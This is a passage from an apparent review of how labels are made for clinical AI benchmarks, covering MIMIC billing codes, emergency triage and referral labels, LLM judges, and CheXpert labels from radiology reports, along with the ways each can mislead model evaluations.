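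Removing unsupported codes raised F1 for all six models, and the increase was statistically significant for the five that the team tested for significance. Precision rose for every model, and recall rose for all but the two simplest. The suggested replacements worked less well. Compared with the original labels, they raised F1 for LAAT and MultiResCNN, made little difference for CAML, and lowered it for the two simplest models. PLM-ICD, the strongest model, did best with the supported codes and worse with the replacements.

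The models ranked in almost the same order as in an earlier replication study, with PLM-ICD first and a simple convolutional network last. This is reassuring for anyone who uses MIMIC only to compare models of this kind. It doesn't show that either set of labels is correct, because label errors that affect all models alike have little effect on their ranking.

Abu Dayeh and colleagues conclude that existing coding models perform better than earlier scores suggested. The experiment doesn't establish this, because both the training labels and the test labels changed. If a summary is labeled with eight codes and a model lists six, five of which match, the model's F1 is 71%. If DeepSeek-V3 then removes from the labels two codes that the model missed, F1 rises to 83%, although the model's answers are the same.

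However, the shorter answer key can't explain the higher precision. If a model's predictions stay fixed, removing codes from the key can only turn correct predictions into false positives. The gain must therefore come from the retraining, which probably taught the models to stop predicting codes that the text doesn't support. Researchers could separate the two effects by training a model on the original labels and scoring it on the checked ones, as Abu Dayeh and colleagues plan to do.

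F1 could rise even if DeepSeek-V3 removed the wrong codes, because the codes with the least obvious evidence are presumably also the hardest for the coding models to predict. Removing them would raise scores whether or not the summary supported them. Abu Dayeh and colleagues left manual validation of DeepSeek-V3's judgements to future work.

Language models can be wrong when they judge a billing code unrelated to a discharge summary. For *MedicalBench*, Yang, Lyng and colleagues (2026) collected MIMIC-IV codes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and o3, had both judged unrelated to the summary. Two medically trained annotators then read each summary independently, and another expert checked their work. The finished benchmark has 352 pairs of a summary and a code in which the annotators found support for the code, and 471 in which they found none.

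One of the supported codes is for kidney failure. The summary excerpt doesn't mention the condition, but it lists calcium acetate, which dialysis patients often take, along with a diuretic and an antiviral common after kidney transplants. GPT-5 classified the code as unrelated, while the annotators judged that the drugs together implied kidney failure. In another case, the evidence for a biopsy of a vertebra was in two passages more than 1,400 tokens apart.

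GPT-5 recognised only 175 of the 352 supported codes and wrongly accepted 102 of the 471 unsupported ones. Yang and colleagues had chosen the pairs to be difficult, so a checker should do better on ordinary codes. The result also depends heavily on the prompt's instructions about what counts as evidence. When they removed the instruction to consider implied evidence, GPT-5 recognised only 85 of the supported codes. Abu Dayeh and colleagues kept only codes with explicit support in the text, so their checked labels may leave out many conditions that a clinician would recognise.

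Coders and clinicians can also reach different answers here. As Searle and colleagues note, coders are not allowed to infer a diagnosis that nobody has written down, so a coder couldn't have assigned kidney failure from the drug list alone. The original coder presumably found the diagnosis named elsewhere in the chart.

### Codes that coders can defend

Outpatient visits have fewer of these problems, since a single note may contain everything a coder needs. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) does not use MIMIC, partly because its codes cover a whole stay, which makes them hard to verify from one note. The paper introduces a dataset of 207 outpatient notes instead. Experts coded each note twice, settled disagreements by arbitration and marked candidate codes from coding systems as valid or invalid.

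Coders differ even when they read the same note. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared those expert codes with a single coder's codes from another project, using 110 notes that both had covered. On average, the two sets shared 73% of the codes that either assigned to a note. If one set served as the reference labels, the other would have an F1 of at most about 84%.

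Two clinical coders then reviewed every code and had to give a written reason for rejecting one. They judged 89.8% of the codes in the expert set defensible, and 86.4% of those in the single coder's set. Removing the rejected codes raised the overlap only to 77%, so most of the disagreement was between codes that a coder could defend. For one note, the two sets had no codes in common, but the reviewers accepted "other constipation" and a code for being unvaccinated against COVID-19 from one set, and "unspecified constipation" and quadriplegia from the other.

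This kind of review misses codes that both sets left out. Zhang and colleagues describe a note from the same collection about a woman who sprained her wrist when she hit a pole while playing tennis. Their model coded the sprain, the collision and the tennis, but the reference labels included only the sprain, so the other two codes counted as errors. Zhang and colleagues argue that the coding guidelines support all three. The MDACE coders might have seen the two extra codes as optional.

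Shing and colleagues call these systematic preferences coding style, and tested whether describing it would help a model. They rated each dataset on ten scales, such as how many of a patient's other conditions its coders tend to include, and added the ratings to the prompt of Claude Opus 4.8. F1 rose on all four outpatient datasets, in one case from 28.8% to 55.2%. Some of this gain may come from a better prompt, since a carefully written prompt without the ratings also raised F1 on all four.

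On MIMIC-IV, the style description lowered F1 from 48.8% to 46.1%. Shing and colleagues suspect that their scales, designed for outpatient visits with about two codes each, don't suit hospital stays with more than 14. Missing evidence may also contribute, since a description of a coder's habits doesn't supply a diagnosis, such as anemia, that the summary omits.

### Billing codes as true diagnoses

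Some researchers use billing codes to test models on diagnosis as well as coding. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025) compared 18 language models (its methods list 21 versions) on 1,000 MIMIC-IV admissions. Each model received patient data such as test results and imaging reports, but no medication history, physical examination or ECG, and had to list possible diagnoses. The 14,403 billing codes for these admissions served as the true diagnoses.

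Sarvari and Al-fagih recognised that many of these codes were impossible to infer from the data, so they used an LLM judge to sort them. The judge first checked whether the model's list covered the diagnosis, either exactly or through a closely related disease. If it did, the code counted as a hit. If not, the judge checked whether the diagnosis could have been made from the data. If it could, the code counted as a miss. Diagnoses that could not have been made from the data were excluded from the score, as were codes that aren't diagnoses, such as homelessness. The hit rate is hits divided by the sum of hits and misses.

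With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, about half of the codes were dropped, and the best model had a hit rate of 99.8%. Switching the judge to GPT-4.1 raised the share of dropped codes to about 60% and lowered GPT-4o's hit rate from about 99% to 93%. GPT-4 Turbo had graded too leniently. For example, it accepted ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, as a hit because the model had mentioned mild heart failure, which can cause rhythm problems. It also counted some unemployment codes as hits. Sarvari and Al-fagih acknowledge that such mistakes probably inflated the scores and that no human reviewed the grading, although three doctors had found the method reliable in an earlier study.

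The order of the judge's questions also favors high scores. A diagnosis that the model finds counts as a hit even if the data didn't support it, but a missed diagnosis counts against the model only if the judge decides that the data supported it. The number of codes scored therefore differs between models, as these results with GPT-4.1 as the judge show. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

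| Model | Hits | Codes counted | Reported hit rate | Hits as a share of all 14,403 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 5,767 | 5,921 | 97.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,394 | 5,575 | 96.8% | 37.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 5,061 | 5,317 | 95.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5,030 | 5,327 | 94.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5,113 | 5,472 | 93.4% | 35.5% |
| o4-mini | 4,630 | 5,045 | 91.8% | 32.1% |

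Llama 4 Scout found more of the diagnoses than either Claude model but had a lower hit rate, because the judge counted more of its omissions as misses. The last column understates diagnostic skill because it includes codes that no doctor could have inferred from the data.

Neither column penalises wrong guesses. Sarvari and Al-fagih didn't report precision because bills don't list every condition, so a diagnosis missing from the bill may still be right. A model can therefore raise its hit rate by listing more possibilities, within the limit on answer length. Clinicians could make the comparison fairer by deciding which diagnoses the data support before any model answers, so that every model is scored against the same list.

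## Triage, referral and diagnosis labels in the emergency department

The labels for a single emergency department visit come from different points in the visit. A nurse sets the triage level within minutes of the patient's arrival, but a doctor may not settle the diagnosis until the patient goes home. MIMIC has no label for which specialist the patient needed. Researchers who want to test a model on triage, diagnosis and referral therefore have to combine an early triage label with a later diagnosis label and create the referral label themselves.

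### How a nurse picks a level

About 94% of US hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, according to *ENA's Triage Offerings*, a page by the Emergency Nurses Association, which acquired the index in 2019. The association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook 5th Edition* sets out four decision points, which the nurse works through in order:

1. Does the patient need an immediate life-saving intervention? If so, the level is 1.
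2. Is the patient in a high-risk situation, confused, lethargic, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
3. How many kinds of resources will the patient need? None means level 5 and one means level 4. For two or more, the nurse goes on to the last step.
4. Are the vital signs in the "danger zone"? If so, the nurse considers level 2. If not, the level is 3.

The Emergency Severity Index counts resources by type, so two blood tests are one resource, but a blood test and an X-ray are two. Intravenous fluids count as a resource, while tablets, splints and crutches don't. In the version 4 handbook, which the physician Wade summarises in *The Emergency Severity Index*, the danger zone for patients over eight years old is a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%.

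The case of the 71-year-old man with fever and shortness of breath shows how much these steps depend on the nurse's judgment. He doesn't need a life-saving intervention, and the nurse decides he isn't high-risk. He will need blood tests and an X-ray, so she checks his vital signs. Suppose his oxygen saturation is 93% and his heart rate is 104. The heart rate is in the danger zone, so she has to consider level 2 but doesn't have to choose it. She chose level 3, but another careful nurse could have chosen level 2.

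### Judging triage by what happened next

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, tried to measure how often nurses choose the wrong triage level. They used records of 5,315,176 adult visits from 2016 to 2020 to 21 emergency departments run by the health system Kaiser Permanente in northern California. There were too many charts to review by hand, so five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote rules that compare the nurse's level with the care the patient later received.

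| Nurse's level | Not urgent enough if the patient had | Too urgent if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | fewer than two kinds of resources and no critical intervention |
| 2 | a life-saving intervention within an hour of arrival | fewer than two kinds of resources |
| 3 | any critical intervention | fewer than two kinds of resources |
| 4 | two or more kinds of resources, a hospital admission or any listed intervention | no resources |
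| 5 | any resource, admission or listed intervention | (not possible) |

By these rules, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of patients, giving 28.9% too urgent a level (overtriage) and 3.3% a level that wasn't urgent enough (undertriage). The undertriaged group is small but includes many of the sickest patients. Among patients who had a life-saving intervention in the first hour, nurses had assigned 46.8% to level 2 and 14.1% to level 3, 4 or 5. Undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals and overtriage rates 2.5-fold, which suggests that local habits affect the levels nurses assign.

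To check the rules, pairs of clinicians from the team reviewed 200 random charts without seeing the algorithm's output, and agreement was 96%. This is good evidence that the software applies the rules as intended, but weaker evidence that the rules are correct, because the reviewers had helped to write them.

Some of the overtriage arises because the rules judge the triage level by the care the patient later received. A nurse who follows the index may give level 2 to a patient with thoughts of suicide because the situation is high-risk. If the patient then needs only a conversation with a psychiatrist, the rules count that level as too urgent. Kaiser's records also didn't reliably show specialist consultations or simple procedures such as stitches, so Sax and colleagues left them out of the resource count. A patient who needed only stitches for a cut would correctly get level 4, but the algorithm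 would count no resources and classify the visit as overtriage.

The rules also miss some errors. If a nurse assigns level 2 to a stable patient who then has a blood test and an X-ray, the algorithm counts the level as correct, even though the correct level was 3. This matters for tests built from MIMIC because most of their patients can be at levels 2 and 3.

The 32.2% therefore measures how often the level failed to predict later care. Researchers shouldn't use it as MIMIC's error rate in a correction formula, because it isn't a rate of label error. The figure does come from the right period, since MIMIC's emergency records end in 2019, also before the index's fifth edition.

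### The same children, two levels

Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* At a hospital in Istanbul, nurses triaged 1,505 children. A paediatric specialist who didn't know the nurse's triage level then assigned their own within 15 to 30 minutes of the child's arrival, before any laboratory results or scans. The paper treats the specialist's level as the gold standard. Neither the nurses nor the specialists assigned level 1 to any child.

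| | Physician: 2 | Physician: 3 | Physician: 4 | Physician: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse: 2 | 48 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nurse: 3 | 62 | 160 | 15 | 3 |
| Nurse: 4 | 19 | 285 | 298 | 276 |
| Nurse: 5 | 0 | 5 | 40 | 293 |

In the paper's table, the nurse and the physician chose the same urgency level for 799 of the 1,505 children (48 + 160 + 298 + 293), or 53.1%. Cohen's kappa calculated from the table is about 0.35, or 0.50 with partial credit for near misses, but the paper reports 0.42. The nurse chose a more urgent level than the physician for 295 children and a less urgent one for 411. The paper gives these figures as 187 and 519, which have the same total but don't match the table.

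Most of the disagreement involves level 4, which nurses assigned to 878 children and physicians to only 353. Nurses assigned level 4 to many children whom physicians placed at level 3 or level 5. They also recognised only 48 of the 129 children whom physicians placed at level 2.

Aygun and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3, both now old models, each child's age, sex, complaint, chronic illnesses and vital signs. ChatGPT 4o matched the physician's triage level for 76.1% of the children and Grok 3 for 47.0%. If this hospital's records went into a benchmark like those built from MIMIC, the nurses' levels would be the reference labels, and a model that agreed with the physician on every child would score 53.1%, the rate at which the nurses agreed with the physician.

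The physicians' levels could be wrong too. Only one physician assessed each child, so the study could not measure how often physicians agreed. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (2026), three senior emergency physicians independently assigned levels on a French triage scale to 657 cases, without seeing the nurse's level or the outcome. They disagreed on 155 cases (23.6%) before discussion. Some of the gap in Istanbul may therefore be ordinary disagreement between clinicians. Physicians also have an advantage in predicting resource use because they order the tests.

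### Three labels for 2,000 patients

*Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) tested models on triage, referral and diagnosis together. The researchers linked MIMIC-IV's emergency records to its discharge summaries and selected 2,000 cases. Each model received the patient's basic details and the "history of present illness", the discharge summary's paragraph on symptoms. In one setting it also received triage vital signs.

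Gaber and colleagues used the nurse's ESI level as the triage label and the primary diagnoses in the discharge summary as the diagnosis labels. For the referral labels, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet name the most likely specialist for each of those diagnoses. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older Claude models and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieval, which first searched 30 million abstracts of medical papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was therefore tested against referral labels it had written, and it also served as the LLM judge for the diagnoses, including its own.

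Exact accuracy counts a model's triage level as correct only if it matches the nurse's. Range accuracy also accepts a level one step more urgent, but never a less urgent one. The rationale is that clinicians differ in their triage decisions and that overestimating urgency is safer than underestimating it.

For referral and diagnosis, each model gave three answers. One patient had alcohol withdrawal, pancreatitis, a low platelet count, schizoaffective disorder and HIV. From this list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced five referral labels: addiction medicine, gastroenterology, hematology, psychiatry and infectious disease. Given only the symptoms, it answered gastroenterology, hepatology and addiction medicine. Two of these three answers match the labels, so its "matched" score is 2/3, where the divisor is the length of the shorter list. Its "at least one" score is 1.

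These are the results with vital signs, in percent, for models that date from 2024:

| Score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieval | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, exact | 65.75 | 64.40 | 61.65 | 59.00 |
| Triage, range | 77.15 | 82.40 | 74.55 | 66.15 |
| Referral, matched | 77.28 | 78.86 | 77.72 | 78.02 |
| Referral, at least one | 86.45 | 88.55 | 87.15 | 87.05 |
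| Diagnosis, matched | 69.77 | 70.26 | 70.51 | 67.46 |
| Diagnosis, at least one | 81.70 | 82.10 | 82.05 | 79.30 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the referral labels and came first on both referral scores, but it beat Claude 3 Haiku by only 0.8 points on one and 1.5 on the other. The test can't show how much any model gained from the choice of labeller, because all the models tested came from the same company, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes.

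Gaber and colleagues defend the use of Claude as a judge by citing research in which models didn't prefer their own answers to those of other models. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about favouritism, but it doesn't address shared errors in the referral labels. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet chooses the wrong specialist for a certain kind of back pain when it writes the labels, it will probably make the same mistake when it answers the test question, and the wrong answer will be scored as correct.

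### What the four clinicians checked

Gaber and colleagues asked four clinicians from Italy, Germany and the United States to review 400 of the 2,000 cases. Two clinicians independently reviewed each of these cases, and each clinician reviewed 200 in total.

For referral, the clinicians saw a diagnosis with the specialty Claude chose for it. On average, they rated 81.5% of the specialties correct and about 97% at least acceptable. The share rated correct ranged from 69% to 94% across clinicians. Two clinicians who reviewed the same cases rated 82% and 69% correct.

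The clinicians rated labels shown to them instead of naming a specialty themselves, which may have made them more likely to agree. They also judged the specialty against the discharge diagnosis, so they would probably have accepted cardiology for the 71-year-old man with heart failure even if no one could have known at triage that he needed a cardiologist. The review didn't cover the nurses' triage levels or whether the discharge diagnoses were right.

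The two clinicians also checked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance as a judge by comparing predicted diagnoses with the discharge diagnoses. Gaber and colleagues converted the clinicians' ratings into a yes or no for whether each pair matched. The model's verdict agreed with at least one clinician in 95.6% of comparisons, but with both in only 70.7%.

The judge agreed with at least one clinician in 95.6% of comparisons and with both in 70.7%. In the remaining 24.9% of comparisons that separate these figures, the two clinicians gave opposite yes-or-no verdicts, so the judge was certain to agree with one of them. A judge that tossed a coin would have agreed with at least one clinician about 62% of the time.

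In the other 75.1% of cases, the clinicians agreed with each other, and Claude gave the same answer as them 94% of the time (70.7 / 75.1). That is a fairer measure of the judge, and a good result. But two clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether a pair of diagnoses matched, and the four systems' matched scores for diagnosis are only about three points apart, so a different clinician's judgments could easily change the systems' order.

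### Histories written with hindsight

The symptom history came from the discharge summary, which a ward doctor wrote after the visit, usually knowing the diagnosis by then. The nurse didn't have this summary when choosing a triage level.

The nurse heard about the 71-year-old man's fever and shortness of breath. By the time the ward doctor writes the history, an ultrasound has shown a weak heart. The doctor may then mention that the man's ankles had been swelling for two weeks and that he had been sleeping on three pillows, both typical signs of heart failure. A model that is given this history and outputs "heart failure" has information that nobody at the front desk had.

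Gaber and colleagues acknowledge this bias and tried to limit it by discarding the rest of the summary. They also removed histories that mentioned the emergency department or were very short or very long. None of these filters would catch a diagnosis named in the history itself. They say audio or video of the patient's first contact with staff would be better, but such recordings weren't available.

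The paper is inconsistent about when the diagnoses were made. It says that every stay lasted less than a day, which would limit the influence of later findings, but also that the diagnosis came after several tests and "possibly after days of observation".

Later information should mostly raise the diagnosis scores. Its effect on triage scores is harder to predict, because the label comes from a nurse who didn't have that information. Suppose the man fainted on the way to hospital and forgot to tell the nurse, but the history mentions it. A model might reasonably choose level 2, and the test would mark it wrong because the nurse chose level 3.

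In *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 10,000 pairs of patient histories from a San Francisco hospital and asked which patient was more urgent. GPT-4 picked the patient with the more urgent Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level in 89% of pairs. The histories came from emergency physicians' notes, and Williams and colleagues note that these may contain information the triage nurse didn't have when assigning the ESI level. A resident physician who read the same histories for 500 of the pairs scored 86%, against 88% for GPT-4. Comparing these two scores is fairer than relying on either alone, because the resident and GPT-4 had the same extra information.

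A prompt can leak information from after triage even if it leaves out the doctor's notes. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) also uses the nurse's level as the correct answer for pairs of MIMIC patients, and takes its patient data from triage records and hospital tables. Primary language and marital status are available only for admitted patients, so their presence in a prompt would reveal that the patient was ill enough to stay. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) describes the safer practice of removing fields that weren't available when the nurse assigned the level.

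### Small models that match the labels

Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, followed the same steps to build a set of 2,083 MIMIC cases. They wanted to know whether a hospital could use small models on its own computers instead of sending patient data to a company. They fine-tuned each of eight open-weight models (1 to 8 billion parameters) in three ways on 60% of the cases and tested them on 20%. For comparison, they tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, without fine-tuning or solved examples.

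This time Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the referral labels, again from the discharge diagnoses, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the diagnoses. The table gives the best fine-tuned result for each score, in percent.

| Score | Best small model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, exact | 65.98 (Qwen3 4B) | 57.89 | 62.68 |
| Triage, range | 80.62 (Qwen3 4B) | 76.79 | 82.54 |
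| Referral, matched | 75.24 (Mistral 7B) | 70.68 | 71.04 |
| Referral, at least one | 87.04 (Mistral 7B) | 84.60 | 85.30 |
| Diagnosis, matched | 68.84 (Mistral 7B) | 71.73 | 74.38 |
| Diagnosis, at least one | 73.96 (Mistral 7B) | 82.34 | 84.10 |

The best small model leads Sonnet by 3.3 points on exact triage, or about 14 of roughly 417 test patients. With a test of this size, Sonnet's score has a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way. The small model's score is also the highest of 24 results on the same patients and may be partly luck. Eleven of the 24 beat Sonnet, so the lead doesn't depend on one model, but a different set of patients could still reverse it.

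Even if the small models' lead over Sonnet is real, they may have learned either to triage better or to predict how Beth Israel's nurses assign levels. They were trained on about 1,250 of those nurses' decisions, while Sonnet was given only a short description of the five levels.

Some of the results suggest that fine-tuning mainly taught the models the nurses' habits. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, matched the nurse's triage level 29% of the time. Afterwards it reached 65%, on par with models several times its size. If fine-tuning had mainly taught clinical judgement, the larger models would probably have kept some of their lead. On diagnosis, where knowing a nurse's habits is little help, the smallest model stayed well behind the larger ones, and all of them stayed behind Sonnet. But diagnosis is also more open-ended and may need more training data.

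Results for the most urgent patients, those at level 1, are harder to interpret. The test set had 33 of these patients, and a fine-tuned Mistral model identified 8. Sonnet identified none, assigning 30 to level 2 and 3 to level 3. Zhang and colleagues regard Sonnet's failure as clinically concerning, and it would be if the patients really needed immediate life-saving treatment.

But Beth Israel's nurses may use level 1 more freely than others. They gave it to 8.2% of the patients in this sample, compared with 0.6% of all visits in Sax and colleagues' study of Kaiser hospitals. Most of that difference is probably because the sample includes only patients with a discharge summary, who are sicker than average. Yet even if Kaiser had admitted all its level 1 patients, they would have made up only about 5% of its admissions. Beth Israel may see more critically ill patients, or its nurses may assign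 level 1 to less severe cases. If the nurses do, some of Sonnet's level 2 answers could be right by the definition in the prompt, and Mistral could have learned the nurses' looser standard.

Range accuracy doesn't help answer the question. A program that answered "level 2" for everyone would be right, or one level too urgent, for every patient whom the nurses put at level 2 or 3. Those are 1,900 of the 2,083 patients, so its range accuracy would be 91.2%, higher than any model's in the study. Sonnet's lead on this score may therefore reflect little more than a tendency to choose urgent levels. One model without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 3B, has a lower range accuracy than exact accuracy. The definitions make that impossible, so the published tables probably contain an error.

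On referral, the small models beat Sonnet at predicting labels that Sonnet had written. This could happen because Sonnet wrote the labels from the discharge diagnoses but was tested with only the symptoms and vital signs, while the small models had been given over a thousand examples of which specialties Sonnet tends to name.

Some of what the models learned may be the labeller's choice of specialty names. In Gaber and colleagues' test, the best model named orthopedics too rarely and orthopedic surgery too often, by nearly the same amount. If the scoring treats these as different specialties, a model gains points by learning which name the labeller prefers. It also gains points by learning that the labeller rarely chooses "emergency medicine", which the best model named too often.

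A hospital may want a tool that triages as its own nurses do, but copying their habits isn't evidence of better triage. To find out whether the small models learned to triage better or only to copy the nurses, researchers could score them against triage levels assigned by clinicians who haven't seen the nurses' choices. Zhang and colleagues recommend clinician-reviewed labels for future studies and list Sonnet's role in the referral labels among their limitations.

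### Labels based on outcomes

Researchers can also label patients by how ill they turned out to be. Wong and Wong (2026) used both kinds of label on the same patients in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*. At a Hong Kong hospital, they tested a system that looks up the local triage guidelines and similar past cases before it chooses one of five triage levels. The system uses DeepSeek-V3, which they also tested without retrieval.

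Two senior nurses independently labelled 236 cases, using only the information available at triage and without seeing the original triage level. A third senior nurse settled disagreements. The system with retrieval matched these labels 80% of the time, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-V3 alone.

Wong and Wong also assigned each of the 226 patients with enough follow-up to one of three outcome tiers. The 13 patients in the top tier had signs of life-threatening illness, such as very abnormal vital signs, emergency surgery or death. The 117 in the middle tier needed a hospital stay or substantial treatment, such as intravenous drugs. The remaining 96 needed neither. Wong and Wong then checked which patients each method had put in the three most urgent levels.

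| Method | Patients in the top two tiers given levels 1–3 | Patients in the lowest tier given levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original triage nurses | 117 of 130 (90.0%) | 78 of 96 (81%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 122 of 130 (93.8%) | 66 of 96 (69%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval | 124 of 130 (95.4%) | 77 of 96 (80%) |

The choice of label changes how good DeepSeek-V3 alone appears to be. It disagreed with the senior nurses on the exact triage level in nearly half of cases, but it missed fewer seriously ill patients than the original triage nurses by rating more mildly ill patients as urgent. Wong and Wong combined both kinds of error in an index that gives more weight to the dangerous ones. DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 20.3 per 100 patients, close to the original nurses' 19.5. The system with retrieval scored 13.7, but its advantage over the original nurses on this index was not statistically significant.

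The system's higher sensitivity was statistically significant, but the difference comes from seven patients, all in the middle tier. Whether a patient belongs in that tier depends partly on what doctors decided to do. For example, a patient given intravenous fluids belongs in it, but a similar patient given tablets might not. Sax and colleagues cite studies in which emergency physicians differed twofold in their use of resources and in how often they admitted patients.

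A deeper problem with outcome labels is that treatment changes outcomes. Suppose two women arrive with the same severe infection and are equally urgent. One gets antibiotics within half an hour and recovers on an ordinary ward, while the other waits four hours and ends up in intensive care. A label based on intensive care admission would count only the second woman as severe. If a nurse had correctly prioritized the first, that decision would look like overtriage.

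The assigned triage level can also affect the care that is later used to judge whether the level was correct. A patient given an urgent level may go to a fully equipped area, where a doctor orders more tests and treatment than the same patient would have had elsewhere. Rules based on resource counts would then label the urgent level correct. Sax and colleagues raise this possibility for overtriaged patients, which would mean their method misses some overtriage. Early treatment and extra testing bias the labels in opposite directions, and past records alone can't show which effect is larger.

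Unequal care could distort the labels in a similar way. Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had a 5% higher risk of overtriage and an 18% higher risk of undertriage than white patients, after adjusting for other factors. The study didn't check for this distortion, but if doctors ordered fewer tests for Black patients with the same symptoms, the rules would count some correct triage levels as too urgent.

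Finally, some outcomes could not have been foreseen at triage. In Sax and colleagues' data, a common sign of undertriage was an injection of concentrated glucose for a patient at level 3. More than half of these patients were taking insulin or similar diabetes drugs. Some may have arrived with low blood sugar that the nurse missed, but others may have been fine at triage and become ill while they waited. For those who became ill later, the label depends on information from after triage, as a discharge diagnosis does.

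Wong and Wong describe both the senior nurses' labels and the outcome tiers as proxies for severity, which nobody can observe directly. A planned study at seven centres, *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, will have trained experts watch routine triage and record the correct level on the spot. They will see the patient rather than a note, and they won't know the outcome. But they will also see the nurse triage the patient, so the nurse's decision may influence theirs.

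## Labels extracted by software from radiology reports

Radiologists write their conclusions in prose, so a person or a program has to turn each report into labels before anyone can test a model on a large collection of chest X-rays. MIMIC-CXR, the chest X-ray part of the MIMIC family, has 227,827 reports, and its standard labels come from two programs, CheXpert and NegBio, that apply fixed rules to the text.

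### From a sentence to a label

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, built the CheXpert labeller for a Stanford Hospital dataset of the same name, with 224,316 X-rays. It covers 12 kinds of abnormality, plus "support devices" such as tubes, and "no finding". It reads only the report's Impression, a short summary of the main findings, and works in three stages:

1. It searches for phrases that radiologists have listed as ways of mentioning each finding.
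2. It checks each mention against rules for uncertainty, then rules for negation, then more rules for uncertainty. The first match decides the result. If nothing matches, the mention counts as positive.
3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the finding positive. Failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, one negated mention makes it negative. A finding that never comes up stays blank.

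The order of the rules matters for a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air around a collapsed lung). One negation rule treats whatever follows "exclude" as absent. If the labeller applied this rule first, it would mark the pneumothorax as negative, although the radiologist meant that there might be one. Instead, the labeller applies the first round of uncertainty rules, which includes "cannot exclude", before the negation rule, so it labels the pneumothorax "uncertain".

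Suppose the X-ray report for the 71-year-old man with fever reads: "Opacity at the right base may represent pneumonia. No pneumothorax." The labels should be:

| Finding | Words that decide it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | "Opacity", with no matching rule | Positive |
| Pneumonia | "may represent" | Uncertain |
| Pneumothorax | "No" | Negative |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | None | Blank |

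Because mentions that match no rule count as positive, a negation that the rules miss becomes a false positive. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show a MIMIC-CXR report that the labeller marked positive for pneumonia, although it concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". Presumably a rule connected "no" to "consolidation" but not to "pneumonia".

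Irvin and colleagues tested the labeller on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled. For pneumonia, its F1 score was 0.99 for detecting mentions of the condition but 0.75 for recognising that a report ruled it out. Missing a negation can produce a false positive, and simulations by Chavoshi and colleagues showed that false positives do the most damage when a finding is rare.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle the uncertain labels. In the Stanford training data, 2.4% of studies are positive for pneumonia and another 8.3% are uncertain. Counting the uncertain studies as positive raises the measured prevalence to 10.8%.

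### What the report says and what the image shows

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a slightly enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), but the radiologist leaves it out of the report because the emergency doctor asked about pneumonia. The software correctly leaves the cardiomegaly label blank, since the report doesn't mention it. However, most tests convert blanks to negatives, so the image is wrongly labeled as showing no cardiomegaly.

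Whether this is a label error depends on the model's input. A language model that extracts findings from the report should leave out cardiomegaly, but a model that reads the X-ray should include it, and the test would count that as a mistake.

In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared labels from images with labels from reports for 500 Stanford studies. Five radiologists had labelled the images without seeing the reports, and another had labelled the Impression sections of the reports without seeing the images. The five radiologists found cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in 151 studies, but the report label was negative in 101 of them. One explanation is that intensive care patients have repeated X-rays, and radiologists often mention cardiomegaly only when something important has changed.

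The opposite disagreement occurred in 65 studies, where the report label was positive for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and the image label was negative. Radiologists who had seen earlier X-rays often wrote that an effusion had "decreased", while colleagues who saw only one image did not think there was enough fluid to count. People produced both sets of labels, so better software could not have prevented this disagreement.

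A recent audit of MIMIC-CXR, *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger gap between software labels and radiologists' readings. Radiologists reviewed 2,160 studies of inpatients who had not needed intensive care and saw an enlarged heart in 1,080 of them. The software labels were positive for only 14 of those (1.3%). Of the 1,066 that the labels missed, 55 had reports that explicitly denied cardiomegaly, and the other 1,011 had reports that didn't mention it.

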